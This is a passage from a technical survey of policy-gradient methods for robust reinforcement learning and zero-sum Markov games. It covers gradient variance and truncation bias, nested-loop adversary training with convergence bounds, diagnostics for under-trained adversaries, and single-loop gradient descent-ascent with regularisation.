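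| GPOMDP, $H=100$ | 100 | 132 | 13,200 |
| Random stopping, GPOMDP | 10 | 475 | 4,750 |
| Ding and colleagues, random horizon | 28.5 | 3,250 | 92,600 |

Ding and colleagues' estimator does poorly here because it uses only one score per trajectory. Random stopping does best, partly because most of the steps in a fixed horizon of 100 have heavily discounted rewards. The ranking could differ in other games.

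Random trajectory lengths have practical drawbacks. Simulators often run many trajectories in parallel, and those that end early leave processors idle unless the program immediately starts new ones. Many simulators also impose a time limit, and random stopping capped at $H$ steps has exactly the same bias as a fixed horizon of $H$. Random stopping also resets the simulator more often, and each reset can take a lot of computation.

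### Policies whose parameters are probabilities

The bounds so far assume a limit on the size of the scores. A policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves has no such limit, because the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$. The usual remedy, which Daskalakis and colleagues also use, is to mix in some uniform exploration:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=(1-\zeta)\,x(a\mid s)+\frac{\zeta}{|\mathcal A|}.$$

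The parameters are now the probabilities $x$, and no action has a probability below $\zeta/|\mathcal A|$. A score can be as large as $|\mathcal A|/\zeta$, but large scores belong to rare actions, so the average squared score is at most

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\frac{(1-\zeta)^2}{\pi(a\mid s)^2}\le\frac{|\mathcal A|^2}{\zeta}.$$

For the scores to have mean zero, one must also subtract their average over the action coordinates. This does not change the update, because the projection that makes the probabilities sum to 1 gives the same result when all of them change by the same amount.

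With ten actions and $\zeta=0.1$, an individual score can reach 90, and the bound on the average squared score is 1,000. The bound for a tabular softmax policy is 1, so the guarantee for direct parameters requires a thousand times as many trajectories. Halving $\zeta$ doubles the variance bound, but increasing $\zeta$ moves the executed policy further from the intended one, as if a random policy took over with probability $\zeta$.

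A minimum action probability also limits the entropy bonus. If no probability falls below 0.01, $-\log\pi$ is at most about 4.6. Zheng and colleagues assume such a minimum for both players' softmax policies, but PANDA's updates do not enforce it.

### Baselines

In the single-state game, all the noise comes from a reward that the protagonist cannot influence. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from every reward eliminates this noise. A baseline for the action at step $t$ can be any quantity that does not depend on that action, and the most common choice is an estimate of the value of $s_t$. Training this estimate alongside the policy gives an actor-critic method.

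In a game with simultaneous moves, the protagonist's baseline may also depend on the adversary's current action $b_t$. The two players choose independently given the state, so $b_t$ contains no information about $a_t$. For example, suppose the adversary alone determines whether the reward is $+1$ or $-1$, each with probability 1/2. The value of the state is 0, so subtracting it does nothing. A baseline that depends on $b_t$ can match each reward exactly and remove the noise. Training then requires access to both players' actions, but the trained protagonist doesn't need them to act.

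A baseline can reduce the variance of each trajectory's gradient estimate, sometimes by a lot, but the error still falls only as $1/\sqrt B$. An inaccurate baseline can increase the variance, but it does not bias the estimate. Many actor-critic methods shorten trajectories by replacing the later rewards with a learned value, and errors in that value do bias the gradient.

### Recursive variance reduction

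Successive policies during training are usually similar, and so are their gradients. Recursive variance reduction uses this by estimating one gradient accurately and then estimating only the changes. Liu and colleagues analyse a method called SRVR-PG, which starts each round with a large batch and then uses small batches of size $B$ for the updates

$$\hat g_k=\hat g_{k-1}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[g(\xi_i\mid\theta_k)-g_w(\xi_i\mid\theta_{k-1})\big].$$

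Both terms in the bracket use the same trajectory, so most of their noise cancels when $\theta_k$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are close. The trajectory comes from the new policy, however, and would have had a different probability under the old one. The term $g_w$ corrects for this by multiplying the contribution of the reward at step $h$ by the importance weight

$$w_{0:h}=\prod_{t=0}^{h}\frac{\pi_{\theta_{k-1}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

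The remaining errors accumulate from one update to the next, which is why the method returns to a large batch at regular intervals.

SRVR-PG needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ trajectories to reach a point with $\|\nabla J\|^2\le\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the ordinary stochastic gradient. If the constants were equal, reducing the gradient norm to 0.01 would take a million trajectories instead of 100 million. *Stochastic Recursive Momentum for Policy Gradient Methods* achieves the same rate by using momentum in the update.

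Liu and colleagues prove that SRVR-PG gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ trajectories, apart from an error caused by the limited policy class. They prove the same rate for the natural policy gradient, improving on an earlier bound of $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. These results require every direction in parameter space to change the policy by at least some minimum amount. Tabular softmax policies violate this condition because they have one redundant parameter per state.

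The method is harder to use when two players learn. If both have changed since the previous estimate, the importance weight must include the ratio of the adversary's probabilities as well as the protagonist's, and the entropy bonuses in $g_w$ must come from the old policies. The weights also become noisier as trajectories get longer. Suppose each player's ratio has a variance of 0.01 at every step. Over 100 steps, the weight then has a variance of 1.7 if one player has changed and 6.3 if both have. If the variance per step is 0.05, the weight's variance is about 130 even when only one player has changed. Policy updates must therefore be small, and the savings shrink as $H$ grows. Liu and colleagues' guarantees cover a single agent in a fixed environment, so they apply to one player only while the other stays fixed.

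### Choosing $H$ and $B$ in practice

The bounds are useful for choosing a starting horizon, but measurements from the actual game give a better batch size. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose an acceptable error $d$ for each player's gradient. If training is supposed to stop when the gradient is shorter than 0.1, $d$ should be well below 0.1.
2. Choose $H$ so that the bias is at most about $d/10$. With $G=2$, $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=2$, the simple bias bound gives $H=88$ and the sharper one $H=65$. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 22 more steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 230 at $\gamma=0.99$.
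3. Check $H$ by running some trajectories for $2H$ steps. The average contribution of the payoffs from step $H$ onwards estimates most of the bias. If it is not small compared with $d$, increase $H$.
4. Run a pilot batch of a few hundred trajectories and compute the sample variance of each player's gradient,
$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2,$$
where $n$ is the size of the pilot batch and $\bar g$ the average gradient. Then set $B=\hat\sigma^2/d^2$, using the larger value if both players share a batch.
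5. Repeat the measurement during training, because the variance changes with both policies.

In the single-state game, an error of 2 requires 33 trajectories when calculated from the measured variance of about 132, and 63 when calculated from the bound. The difference is often much larger in games where most scores are far below the worst case.

Deep-learning libraries usually return only the average gradient of a batch. To estimate the variance of that average without storing a gradient for every trajectory, one can split the batch into 20 equal groups and compute the average gradient of each. The sample variance of the 20 group averages, divided by 20, is the estimate.

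The length of the average gradient is a misleading measure of convergence because noise makes it longer. Its expected squared length is the squared length of the true truncated gradient plus $\sigma^2/B$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimate from one trajectory and $B$ is the number of trajectories. With $\sigma^2=4{,}000$ and $B=1{,}000$, the average typically has a length of about 2 even where the true truncated gradient is zero. The inner product of the average gradients from two independent half-batches is an unbiased estimate of the true truncated gradient's squared length, though it can be negative when that gradient is small.

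Measured variance can also be too low when a policy is almost deterministic. In the decision between rewards of 2 and 1, the better action has a probability of 0.000045 at $x=-10$. About 96% of batches of 1,000 samples don't contain it, so all their samples are identical and the measured variance is zero. The estimated gradient is then about $-0.000045$, although the true one is $+0.0005$, so training moves further away from the better action while the zero variance makes the estimate look exact. Recording the smallest action probability in the visited states helps to detect this. With few actions and a learned estimate of their values, one can average over all the actions in each visited state instead of only the sampled ones, but this introduces any bias in the value estimates.

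## Nested loops: training the adversary to near its best response before each protagonist update

The previous section estimated gradients for improving the protagonist against its current adversary. Robust training instead needs the gradient of the robust objective $\Phi(\theta)=\min_\phi J(\theta,\phi)$, in which the adversary adapts fully to the protagonist. A nested loop approximates this gradient by freezing the protagonist and training the adversary for many steps before each protagonist update.

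### The algorithm

Choose starting parameters for both players, step sizes $\eta$ and $\beta$, a horizon $H$, batch sizes $B$ for the protagonist and $B_a$ for the adversary, and the number $K$ of adversary steps per protagonist update. Then, for $t=0,1,\dots,T-1$:

1. Start from the previous adversary, $\phi_{t,0}=\phi_{t-1}$ (or from the initial adversary if $t=0$).
2. Repeat for $k=0,\dots,K-1$: run $B_a$ trajectories with $\theta_t$ and $\phi_{t,k}$, average the adversary's gradient estimates to get $\hat g_\phi$, and set $\phi_{t,k+1}=\phi_{t,k}-\beta\hat g_\phi$.
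3. Set $\phi_t=\phi_{t,K}$.
4. Run $B$ new trajectories with $\theta_t$ and $\phi_t$, and average the protagonist's gradient estimates to get $\hat g_\theta$.
5. Set $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\hat g_\theta$.

The trajectories in line 4 have to be new. The last inner batch came from $\phi_{t,K-1}$, and its noise helped determine $\phi_t$, so reusing it would bias the protagonist's gradient. If the parameters are action probabilities, each update also needs a projection that makes them sum to 1.

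The guarantee below applies to the average over all $T$ rounds, so it covers a $\theta_t$ picked at random but not necessarily the last one. In practice, one would test several candidates against newly trained adversaries and keep the best.

### Why the protagonist can ignore the adversary's reaction

When $\theta$ changes, the best response $\phi^*(\theta)$ changes too, so one might expect to have to differentiate through the adversary's training. This turns out to be unnecessary. For a small change $d$ in $\theta$, the definition of $\Phi$ as a minimum gives

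$$J(\theta+d,\phi^*(\theta+d))-J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta+d))\;\le\;\Phi(\theta+d)-\Phi(\theta)\;\le\;J(\theta+d,\phi^*(\theta))-J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)).$$

Within each bound the adversary stays the same and only $\theta$ changes. If the best response varies continuously, the two bounds agree to first order, and

$$\nabla\Phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)).$$

This is Danskin's theorem, known in economics as the envelope theorem. It still holds when several parameter settings are best responses, as long as they all produce the same policy. A positive adversary temperature $\tau_a$ guarantees that they do when there are finitely many actions and the adversary's policy class contains the best response.

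With $\tau_a=0$, $\Phi$ can have kinks. In the two-by-two game from the section on entropy, where $x$ is the probability of the protagonist's first action, the slope jumps from 4 to $-2$ at the optimum, $x=1/3$. A nested loop with a constant step size keeps stepping back and forth across this point, and the gradient it measures does not shrink as $x$ approaches $1/3$.

The guarantee also requires $\Phi$ to be smooth, which depends on how fast the best response changes with $\theta$. Suppose $J$ is jointly $\ell$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance moved by the two players' combined parameter vector. If the best response is $L_*$-Lipschitz in $\theta$, then $\Phi$ is smooth with constant $L=\ell(1+L_*)$.

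The PL condition for the adversary's problem, $\|\nabla_\phi J\|^2\ge c\,(J-\Phi)$, gives a value for $L_*$. When the protagonist moves a distance $d$, the adversary's gradient at its old best response grows from zero to at most $\ell d$, so the adversary can gain at most $\ell^2d^2/c$. PL also implies that the distance to the nearest best response is at most $\sqrt{4/c}$ times the square root of that gain. The best response therefore moves by at most $2\ell d/c$, so $L_*=2\ell/c$.

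Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, prove such a bound when each player's parameters are action probabilities, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. They note that the result was previously known only for unconstrained problems with PL conditions on both sides.

In the two-by-two game, $J$ is linear in $x$ for a fixed adversary, so all the curvature of $\Phi$ comes from the adversary's response. With $\tau_p=0$ and $\tau_a>0$, the smoothness constant is $9/\tau_a$. Lowering $\tau_a$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the largest safe step from $1/9$ to $1/90$.

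### The basic guarantee

Let $e_t$ be the bias of the protagonist's gradient estimate as an estimate of $\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)$, and let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance from one trajectory. The batch average then equals $\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)+e_t$ plus noise with mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2/B$. Because $\Phi$ is $L$-smooth, a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\mathbb E\,\Phi(\theta_{t+1})\ge\Phi(\theta_t)+\eta\,\langle\nabla\Phi,\nabla\Phi+e_t\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\Big(\|\nabla\Phi+e_t\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\Big).$$

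The inner product equals $\tfrac12\big(\|\nabla\Phi\|^2+\|\nabla\Phi+e_t\|^2-\|e_t\|^2\big)$. If $\eta\le1/L$, the terms containing $\|\nabla\Phi+e_t\|^2$ add up to something non-negative and can be dropped. Rearranging leaves

$$\|\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac2\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\Phi(\theta_{t+1})-\Phi(\theta_t)\big]+\|e_t\|^2+\frac{L\eta\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Averaged over all rounds, the differences in $\Phi$ cancel except for the first and last values, which differ by at most the possible improvement $\Delta=\max\Phi-\Phi(\theta_0)$. Hence

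$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|e_t\|^2+\frac{L\eta\sigma^2}{B}.$$

More updates shrink the first term and a larger batch shrinks the last, but neither affects the bias term. If the adversary is always under-trained by the same amount, longer training does not remove the resulting bias.

### What the bias consists of

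The bias has two parts. One comes from cutting trajectories off at $H$, and the previous section bounds its size, $b_H$. The other comes from using $\phi_t$ instead of a best response, and joint smoothness limits it to $\ell$ times the distance between them. If the adversary's objective is within $\delta$ of its minimum, the PL condition bounds that distance, so

$$\|e_t\|^2\le2b_H^2+\frac{8\ell^2\delta}{c}.$$

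The inner-loop error can reverse the direction of the protagonist's update. In the two-by-two game with $\tau_p=0$ and $\tau_a=1$, suppose the protagonist is at $x=0.6$, above its optimum of 0.449. The adversary plays its first action with probability $y$. It starts at $y=0.5$ and takes exact gradient steps of size 1 on the log-odds of that action.

| Adversary steps | $y$ | Protagonist's gradient in $x$ | Protagonist's payoff |
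|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.291 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.194 | −0.83 | 0.11 |
| Best response | 0.168 | −0.99 | 0.07 |

With fewer than three adversary steps, the protagonist moves further away from its optimum.

### Choosing $T$, $B$, $H$ and $K$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the target for the average squared gradient norm, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ corresponds to a gradient length of about 0.1. Allowing $\varepsilon/4$ for each of the four error sources gives

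$$T\ge\frac{8\Delta}{\eta\varepsilon},\qquad B\ge\frac{4L\eta\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},\qquad b_H\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/8},\qquad\delta\le\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{32\ell^2}.$$

The product $TB = 32L\Delta\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ does not depend on the step size, so small steps with small batches need as many protagonist trajectories as large steps with large batches. But every protagonist update requires another inner loop, so the nested method works best with the largest safe step, $\eta=1/L$.

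The truncation bias falls roughly as $\gamma^H$, so $H$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. With $G=2$, $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the sharper bias bound from the previous section gives $H=82$ for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

The same smoothness argument applies to the adversary's updates. With exact gradients and a step size of $1/\ell$, each inner step multiplies the adversary's remaining gap by at most $1-c/(2\ell)$. With noise and truncation, the gap instead levels off at no more than $(b_H^2+\sigma^2/B_a)/c$ on average. This level has to be below $\delta$, so the adversary may need a longer horizon than the protagonist.

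The table shows what this implies for the optimistic round values $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\sigma^2=100$ for both players, and $\ell=\Delta=1$. The calculation ignores truncation and assumes the adversary starts each inner loop with a gap of $\delta_0=1$.

| Quantity | Formula | $c=1$ | $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of $\Phi$ | $L=\ell(1+2\ell/c)$ | 3 | 21 |
| Protagonist updates | $T=8L\Delta/\varepsilon$ | 2,400 | 16,800 |
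| Protagonist batch | $B=4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Allowed adversary gap | $\delta=c\varepsilon/(32\ell^2)$ | 0.00031 | 0.000031 |
| Adversary batch | $B_a=2\sigma^2/(c\delta)$ | 640,000 | 64 million |
| Adversary steps per update | $K=(2\ell/c)\log(2\delta_0/\delta)$ | 18 | 222 |

The adversary uses more than 99% of the trajectories in both columns. The total is about 28 billion for $c=1$ and 240 trillion for $c=0.1$, because it grows roughly as $1/c^4$. As the target accuracy $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the total grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithm, which matches the single-agent rate apart from the logarithm.

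Starting each inner loop from the previous adversary reduces the number of adversary steps needed. Near the end of training, when the protagonist's gradient has a length of about 0.1, one protagonist update changes the adversary's problem only slightly. For $c=1$, the bounds then require about 7 adversary steps instead of 18.

### When the inner loop succeeds

Even with the protagonist frozen, the adversary needs a reasonably large PL constant to learn quickly, and entropy helps in two ways.

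It ties the adversary's value to its policy. In the entropy section, choosing probabilities other than the best response cost $\tau$ times a KL divergence in a single state. Adding up these costs over time gives

$$J(\theta,\phi)-\Phi(\theta)=\frac{\tau_a}{1-\gamma}\sum_sd(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu_\phi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\nu^*(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $\nu^*$ is the best response and $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the players spend in state $s$. An adversary that is nearly optimal in value must therefore be close to $\nu^*$ in the states it visits often. Without entropy, two very different adversaries can do equal damage and give the protagonist opposite gradients.

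Entropy also keeps the best response away from deterministic policies, where softmax gradients vanish. Suppose the adversary chooses whether the protagonist receives a payoff of 2 or 1, with $\tau_a=1$. Its best response chooses 1 with probability 0.73. Near that point, the squared gradient divided by the remaining gap to the optimum is about 0.39. Without entropy, this ratio would go to zero as the gap closed.

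The benefit is only local. The ratio is 0.0013 when the adversary gives 1 with probability 0.0067, and about $2\times10^{-7}$ when that probability is 0.000045. In a one-shot game with a softmax policy, $c$ is at least $2\tau_a$ times the square of the smallest action probability, so PL holds wherever all probabilities stay above some minimum. In a longer game, the adversary must also visit every state often enough to learn there.

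A low temperature makes plain gradient descent very slow. At $\tau_a=0.1$, the best response in this example gives 2 with probability only 0.000045, and the ratio near the optimum is about $9\times10^{-6}$. The temperature that best represents a worst-case adversary can therefore be too low for efficient training.

The natural policy gradient avoids these flat regions. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, use it to train the adversary against a frozen protagonist. With a separate parameter for every state and action and a step size of $(1-\gamma)/\tau_a$, each update sets

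$$\nu_{k+1}(b\mid s)\propto\exp\big(-Q_k(s,b)/\tau_a\big),$$

where $Q_k$ is the regularised value of the adversary's action $b$, averaged over the protagonist's actions. In the decision between 2 and 1, this reaches the best response in one step from any starting point.

With exact gradients, Zhao and colleagues bound the inner-loop error by a multiple of $1/K$ without entropy and of $\gamma^K$ with it. If $\gamma=0.9$ and all problem-dependent factors equal 1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about a million steps without entropy and 88 with it. The faster rate applies to the regularised problem, and the entropy version of their theorem, as printed, omits the regularisation bias of up to $\tau_a\log|\mathcal B|/(1-\gamma)$.

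### From a stationary point to a near-optimal policy

The basic guarantee ensures only that the method finds a point where $\nabla\Phi$ is small. Showing that the protagonist is nearly optimal also requires the gradient dominance property from the background section, applied to the protagonist.

Suppose $\nabla\Phi(\theta)$ is nearly zero and $\phi^*$ is the adversary's unique best response. The protagonist's gradient against $\phi^*$ is then also nearly zero, and gradient dominance limits what it could gain against $\phi^*$ to some small $\kappa$. Therefore

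$$\max_{\theta'}\min_\phi J(\theta',\phi)\;\le\;\max_{\theta'}J(\theta',\phi^*)\;\le\;J(\theta,\phi^*)+\kappa=\Phi(\theta)+\kappa.$$

The protagonist's worst case is within $\kappa$ of the best achievable, and the two policies form an approximate equilibrium. At a kink in the worst-case value, the argument requires a mixture of the adversary's best responses. In the two-by-two game without entropy, both of the adversary's actions are best responses at $x=1/3$, but the protagonist's gradient is zero only if the adversary plays the first action with probability $1/3$.

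When the parameters are action probabilities, Kalogiannis and colleagues prove gradient dominance with an explicit constant. The available first-order improvement is at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)}{2\sqrt2}$$

times the remaining gap. Their payoffs are discounted averages over time instead of sums. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten equally likely starting states, the constant is about 0.0035. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 then requires a first-order improvement below 0.000035. If some state never occurs as a starting state, the constant is zero and the bound says nothing. For neural network policies, gradient dominance has to be checked separately and may fail.

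### Handling kinks in the robust objective

Robust MDPs usually have no regulariser on the adversary, so $\Phi$ may have kinks. Wang and colleagues still prove global convergence for double-loop robust policy gradient (DRPG). Its inner loop searches the ambiguity set for a nearly worst-case transition kernel, and its outer loop takes a projected gradient step on the action probabilities.

Their proof uses a smoothed version of $\Phi$, the Moreau envelope. In terms of rewards, it is

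$$\Phi_{\text{env}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\big[\Phi(\pi')-\ell_\pi\|\pi'-\pi\|^2\big],$$

where $\ell_\pi$ is the smoothness constant of $J$ in the policy. The envelope is differentiable even where $\Phi$ is not, and its gradient goes to zero as the policy approaches an optimal kink. Wang and colleagues show that the protagonist's distance from the optimal value is at most a constant times the length of this gradient, provided every state has a positive starting probability.

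Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ outer steps, with very large constants. For example, with five equally likely starting states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and the most favourable step size, the theorem requires about $10^{26}$ outer steps for an error of 0.1, when values range from 0 to 10.

The outer-loop theorem holds for any compact ambiguity set if the inner loop reaches the required precision, but reaching it can be NP-hard without rectangularity. For convex rectangular sets, Wang and colleagues prove that the projected gradient method gets within $\delta$ of the worst case in $O(\delta^{-2})$ steps. They also require the tolerance $\delta$ at each outer step to be at most $\gamma$ times the previous one, and warn that inner-loop errors can otherwise break convergence. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on the number of inner steps grows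 more than a billionfold over 100 outer steps.

Robust value iteration handles this schedule much better, since each sweep over the states reduces the error by a factor of $\gamma$. The tighter tolerance then requires about one extra sweep per outer step. But each sweep solves an optimisation problem in every state, which needs an explicit description of the ambiguity set. When $\Phi$ is smooth, the basic guarantee depends only on the average error, so a constant tolerance is enough for a fixed accuracy target.

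For larger problems, Wang and colleagues give the adversary fewer parameters. It multiplies each nominal transition probability by an exponential function of features of the next state, the same form as the worst kernel when a KL divergence limits the adversary. In an inventory problem, DRPG with this adversary found policies with a much lower worst-case cost than ordinary policy gradient did. On small random MDPs, where Wang and colleagues could compute the exact answer, the error of DRPG without this simplification fell towards zero.

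### Smoothing the adversary with another regulariser

Kalogiannis and colleagues remove the kinks by regularising the adversary, though not with entropy. They study convex Markov games, in which a player's payoff may depend non-linearly on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Ordinary Markov games are the special case where this dependence is linear.

These visit frequencies form the occupancy measure $\lambda$. For a fixed opponent, the payoff is a complicated function of the policy but a concave or convex function of $\lambda$, and each policy corresponds to exactly one $\lambda$. Adding the penalty $\frac\mu2\|\lambda\|^2$ makes the adversary's minimisation problem strongly convex in $\lambda$. The problem then satisfies a version of the PL condition in the policy, the best response is unique, and $\Phi$ is smooth.

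The nested algorithm, Nest-PG, uses the penalty only in the adversary's updates. The protagonist's updates omit it because its gradient depends on both policies, and the protagonist does not have access to the adversary's. This omission adds a bias of at most $\mu$ times a constant, so $\mu$ has to shrink in proportion to the target error $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\mu$ also reduces the PL constant, which slows the inner loop.

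Nest-PG provably reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-11/2}$ iterations, counting both loops and ignoring a logarithmic factor. If each player's payoff is already strongly concave in that player's own occupancy measure, no penalty is needed, and the number of iterations grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The batch sizes are far beyond anything feasible. Apart from factors for the numbers of states and actions, they are

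$$B\propto\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^{32}},\qquad B_a\propto\frac{1}{\varepsilon^8(1-\gamma)^{52}}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, the discount factor alone multiplies the protagonist's batch size by $10^{32}$ and the adversary's by $10^{52}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, these factors become $10^{64}$ and $10^{104}$. Multiplying the number of iterations by the adversary's batch size gives a total on the order of $\varepsilon^{-13.5}$ trajectories. The theorem shows that a polynomial number of samples is enough, but it is not useful for choosing a batch size.

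Another experiment ran Nest-PG on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action, where the state is the previous pair of moves. Over 100 random starts, the amount an opponent could gain fell towards a small positive value that depended on $\mu$. It fell more steadily with 100 adversary steps per protagonist update than with 10. The test had only 16 states, so it provides little evidence about large problems.

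### Changing the outer loop

An accurate inner loop can also be used with an outer loop that does not follow $\nabla\Phi$. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate form of value iteration, which turns each state into a one-shot game, as in the section on entropy. They approximately solve these games to get the protagonist's policy, train the adversary against it, and use the resulting values in the next round.

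When the players learn from samples and choose actions by a softmax over linear features, the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples to bring the protagonist's guarantee within $\varepsilon$ of the max-min value. Zhao and colleagues compare this with $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$ for the earlier method of Daskalakis and colleagues, which makes different assumptions. If the features cannot represent the required updates, there is an additional error that more samples do not remove.

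The result requires a simulator that can restart at any time, action probabilities bounded away from zero, and starting states varied enough to cover any state the two players might reach. The constants that measure this coverage can be as large as the number of states. These conditions are easier to meet with a simulated robot than a physical one. The theorem does not cover a deep network trained by following $\nabla\Phi$.

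### Continuous time

A robot's motion follows differential equations, which a simulator approximates in small time steps. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, apply a nested loop to such equations directly. Their adversary chooses parameters $\xi$ of the dynamics

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=\bar f(t,x_t,u_t)+g_\xi(t,x_t,u_t),$$

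where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control and $\bar f$ the nominal model. The objective is the total undiscounted cost over a fixed period.

The adversary's gradient can be computed in two passes, without score functions. The first simulates forwards in time and records the states. The second works backwards and finds how much a small change in each state would affect the final cost. Combining the two shows how the cost depends on $\xi$. Veeravalli and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the variance of score-function estimators grows exponentially in continuous time.

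With exact gradients, the reported convergence is linear for the final policy. With sampled gradients, the reported sample complexity is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ up to logarithmic factors, but this result is for the average over training instead of the final policy. The analysis assumes smooth dynamics and costs, bounded derivatives, a limit on how much the dynamics may change between adversary updates, and PL conditions for both players.

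Smoothness and bounded derivatives do not guarantee PL. For example, suppose the control is $u=\theta^3$ and the cost is $(u-1)^2$. Both are smooth with bounded derivatives over a bounded range of $\theta$, but the gradient is zero at $\theta=0$, where the cost is 1 rather than its minimum of 0. Relying on the fast rate therefore requires checking the PL conditions for the chosen policy class. Veeravalli and colleagues tested their method on linear-quadratic control problems with dynamics given by neural networks, and report that robust methods designed for discrete time did poorly on these problems.

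### Detecting an under-trained adversary

The return recorded during training is the protagonist's return against $\phi_t$, which is never lower than its return against a best response. This return can be high simply because the adversary has had too little training. In the two-by-two example, the protagonist's return was 0.44 after one adversary step but only 0.07 against the regularised best response.

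To check whether $K$ is large enough, one can freeze the protagonist at several points during training and train the adversary for another $10K$ steps. If the protagonist's return falls by more than the sampling error, the inner loop was too short. For entropy-regularised training, the return should include both entropy bonuses, since the adversary minimises that total. A separate test with $\tau_a=0$ measures how much worse the protagonist would do against a fully adversarial opponent.

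A small adversary gradient does not establish that the adversary has finished learning, because softmax gradients also nearly vanish at poor, almost deterministic policies. An adversary that inherits its parameters from the previous round can remain stuck at such a policy throughout training. Training a few new adversaries from nearly uniform policies as well is a useful check. If one of them does more damage than the inherited adversary, training the inherited one for longer may not close the gap.

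If the protagonist's return repeatedly climbs and then drops sharply during training, the adversary may be falling behind and then catching up. Doubling $K$ should reduce these swings if the inner loop is the cause. If they persist, the protagonist's step size may be too large, or $\Phi$ may have a kink.

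## Single loops: updating both players in every iteration

In the previous section's example, the adversary used more than 99% of the trajectories. A single loop avoids this by updating each player once per iteration. The protagonist then follows its gradient against an adversary that is only partly trained, and the two players' policies may cycle instead of converging.

### Gradient descent-ascent

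The simplest single loop is gradient descent-ascent. In its simultaneous form, both players compute their gradients at the same pair of policies:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t,\phi_t),\qquad\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-\beta\nabla_\phi J(\theta_t,\phi_t).$$

The alternating form updates the adversary against the protagonist's new policy, using the gradient $\nabla_\phi J(\theta_{t+1},\phi_t)$. This requires a second batch of trajectories, whereas simultaneous updates can share one.

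The game $f(x,y)=xy$ shows what can go wrong. The protagonist chooses $x$ to maximise $f$, the adversary chooses $y$ to minimise it, and the equilibrium is $(0,0)$. With equal step sizes, simultaneous updates give $x'=x+\eta y$ and $y'=y-\eta x$, so

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With a step size of $\eta=0.1$, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and finish each lap 37% further from it. With a smaller step size, they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

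Alternating updates do slightly better. They keep $x^2+\eta xy+y^2$ constant, so for $\eta<2$ the players go round an ellipse indefinitely. Their average position approaches the equilibrium, but the policies do not converge to it.

### How regularisation damps the cycle

Now give each player a small penalty for moving away from zero:

$$f_\tau(x,y)=xy-\frac\tau2x^2+\frac\tau2y^2.$$

The simultaneous updates become $x'=(1-\eta\tau)x+\eta y$ and $y'=(1-\eta\tau)y-\eta x$. Each step now multiplies the distance by

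$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2},$$

which is below 1 exactly when $\eta<2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$. For $\tau=0.1$ the limit is about 0.198. Even the best step size, about 0.099, shortens the distance by only 0.5% per step, so halving it takes 139 steps. At $\tau=0.01$ halving it takes about 13,900, because the number grows as $1/\tau^2$.

The order of the updates matters much more with some damping. With alternating updates, the distance is eventually multiplied by $1-\eta\tau$ per iteration on average, and far larger steps are stable than with simultaneous updates. At $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=1$ the factor is 0.9, so halving the distance takes about 7 iterations. This faster convergence easily makes up for needing a second batch in each iteration.

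Matching pennies with entropy regularisation is almost the same game. If $x$ and $y$ are the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half, the expected payoff is $4xy$, and near an even split the players' entropies are about $\log2-2x^2$ and $\log2-2y^2$. The regularised payoff is then approximately $4f_\tau(x,y)$, so the only difference is that the step sizes must be four times smaller.

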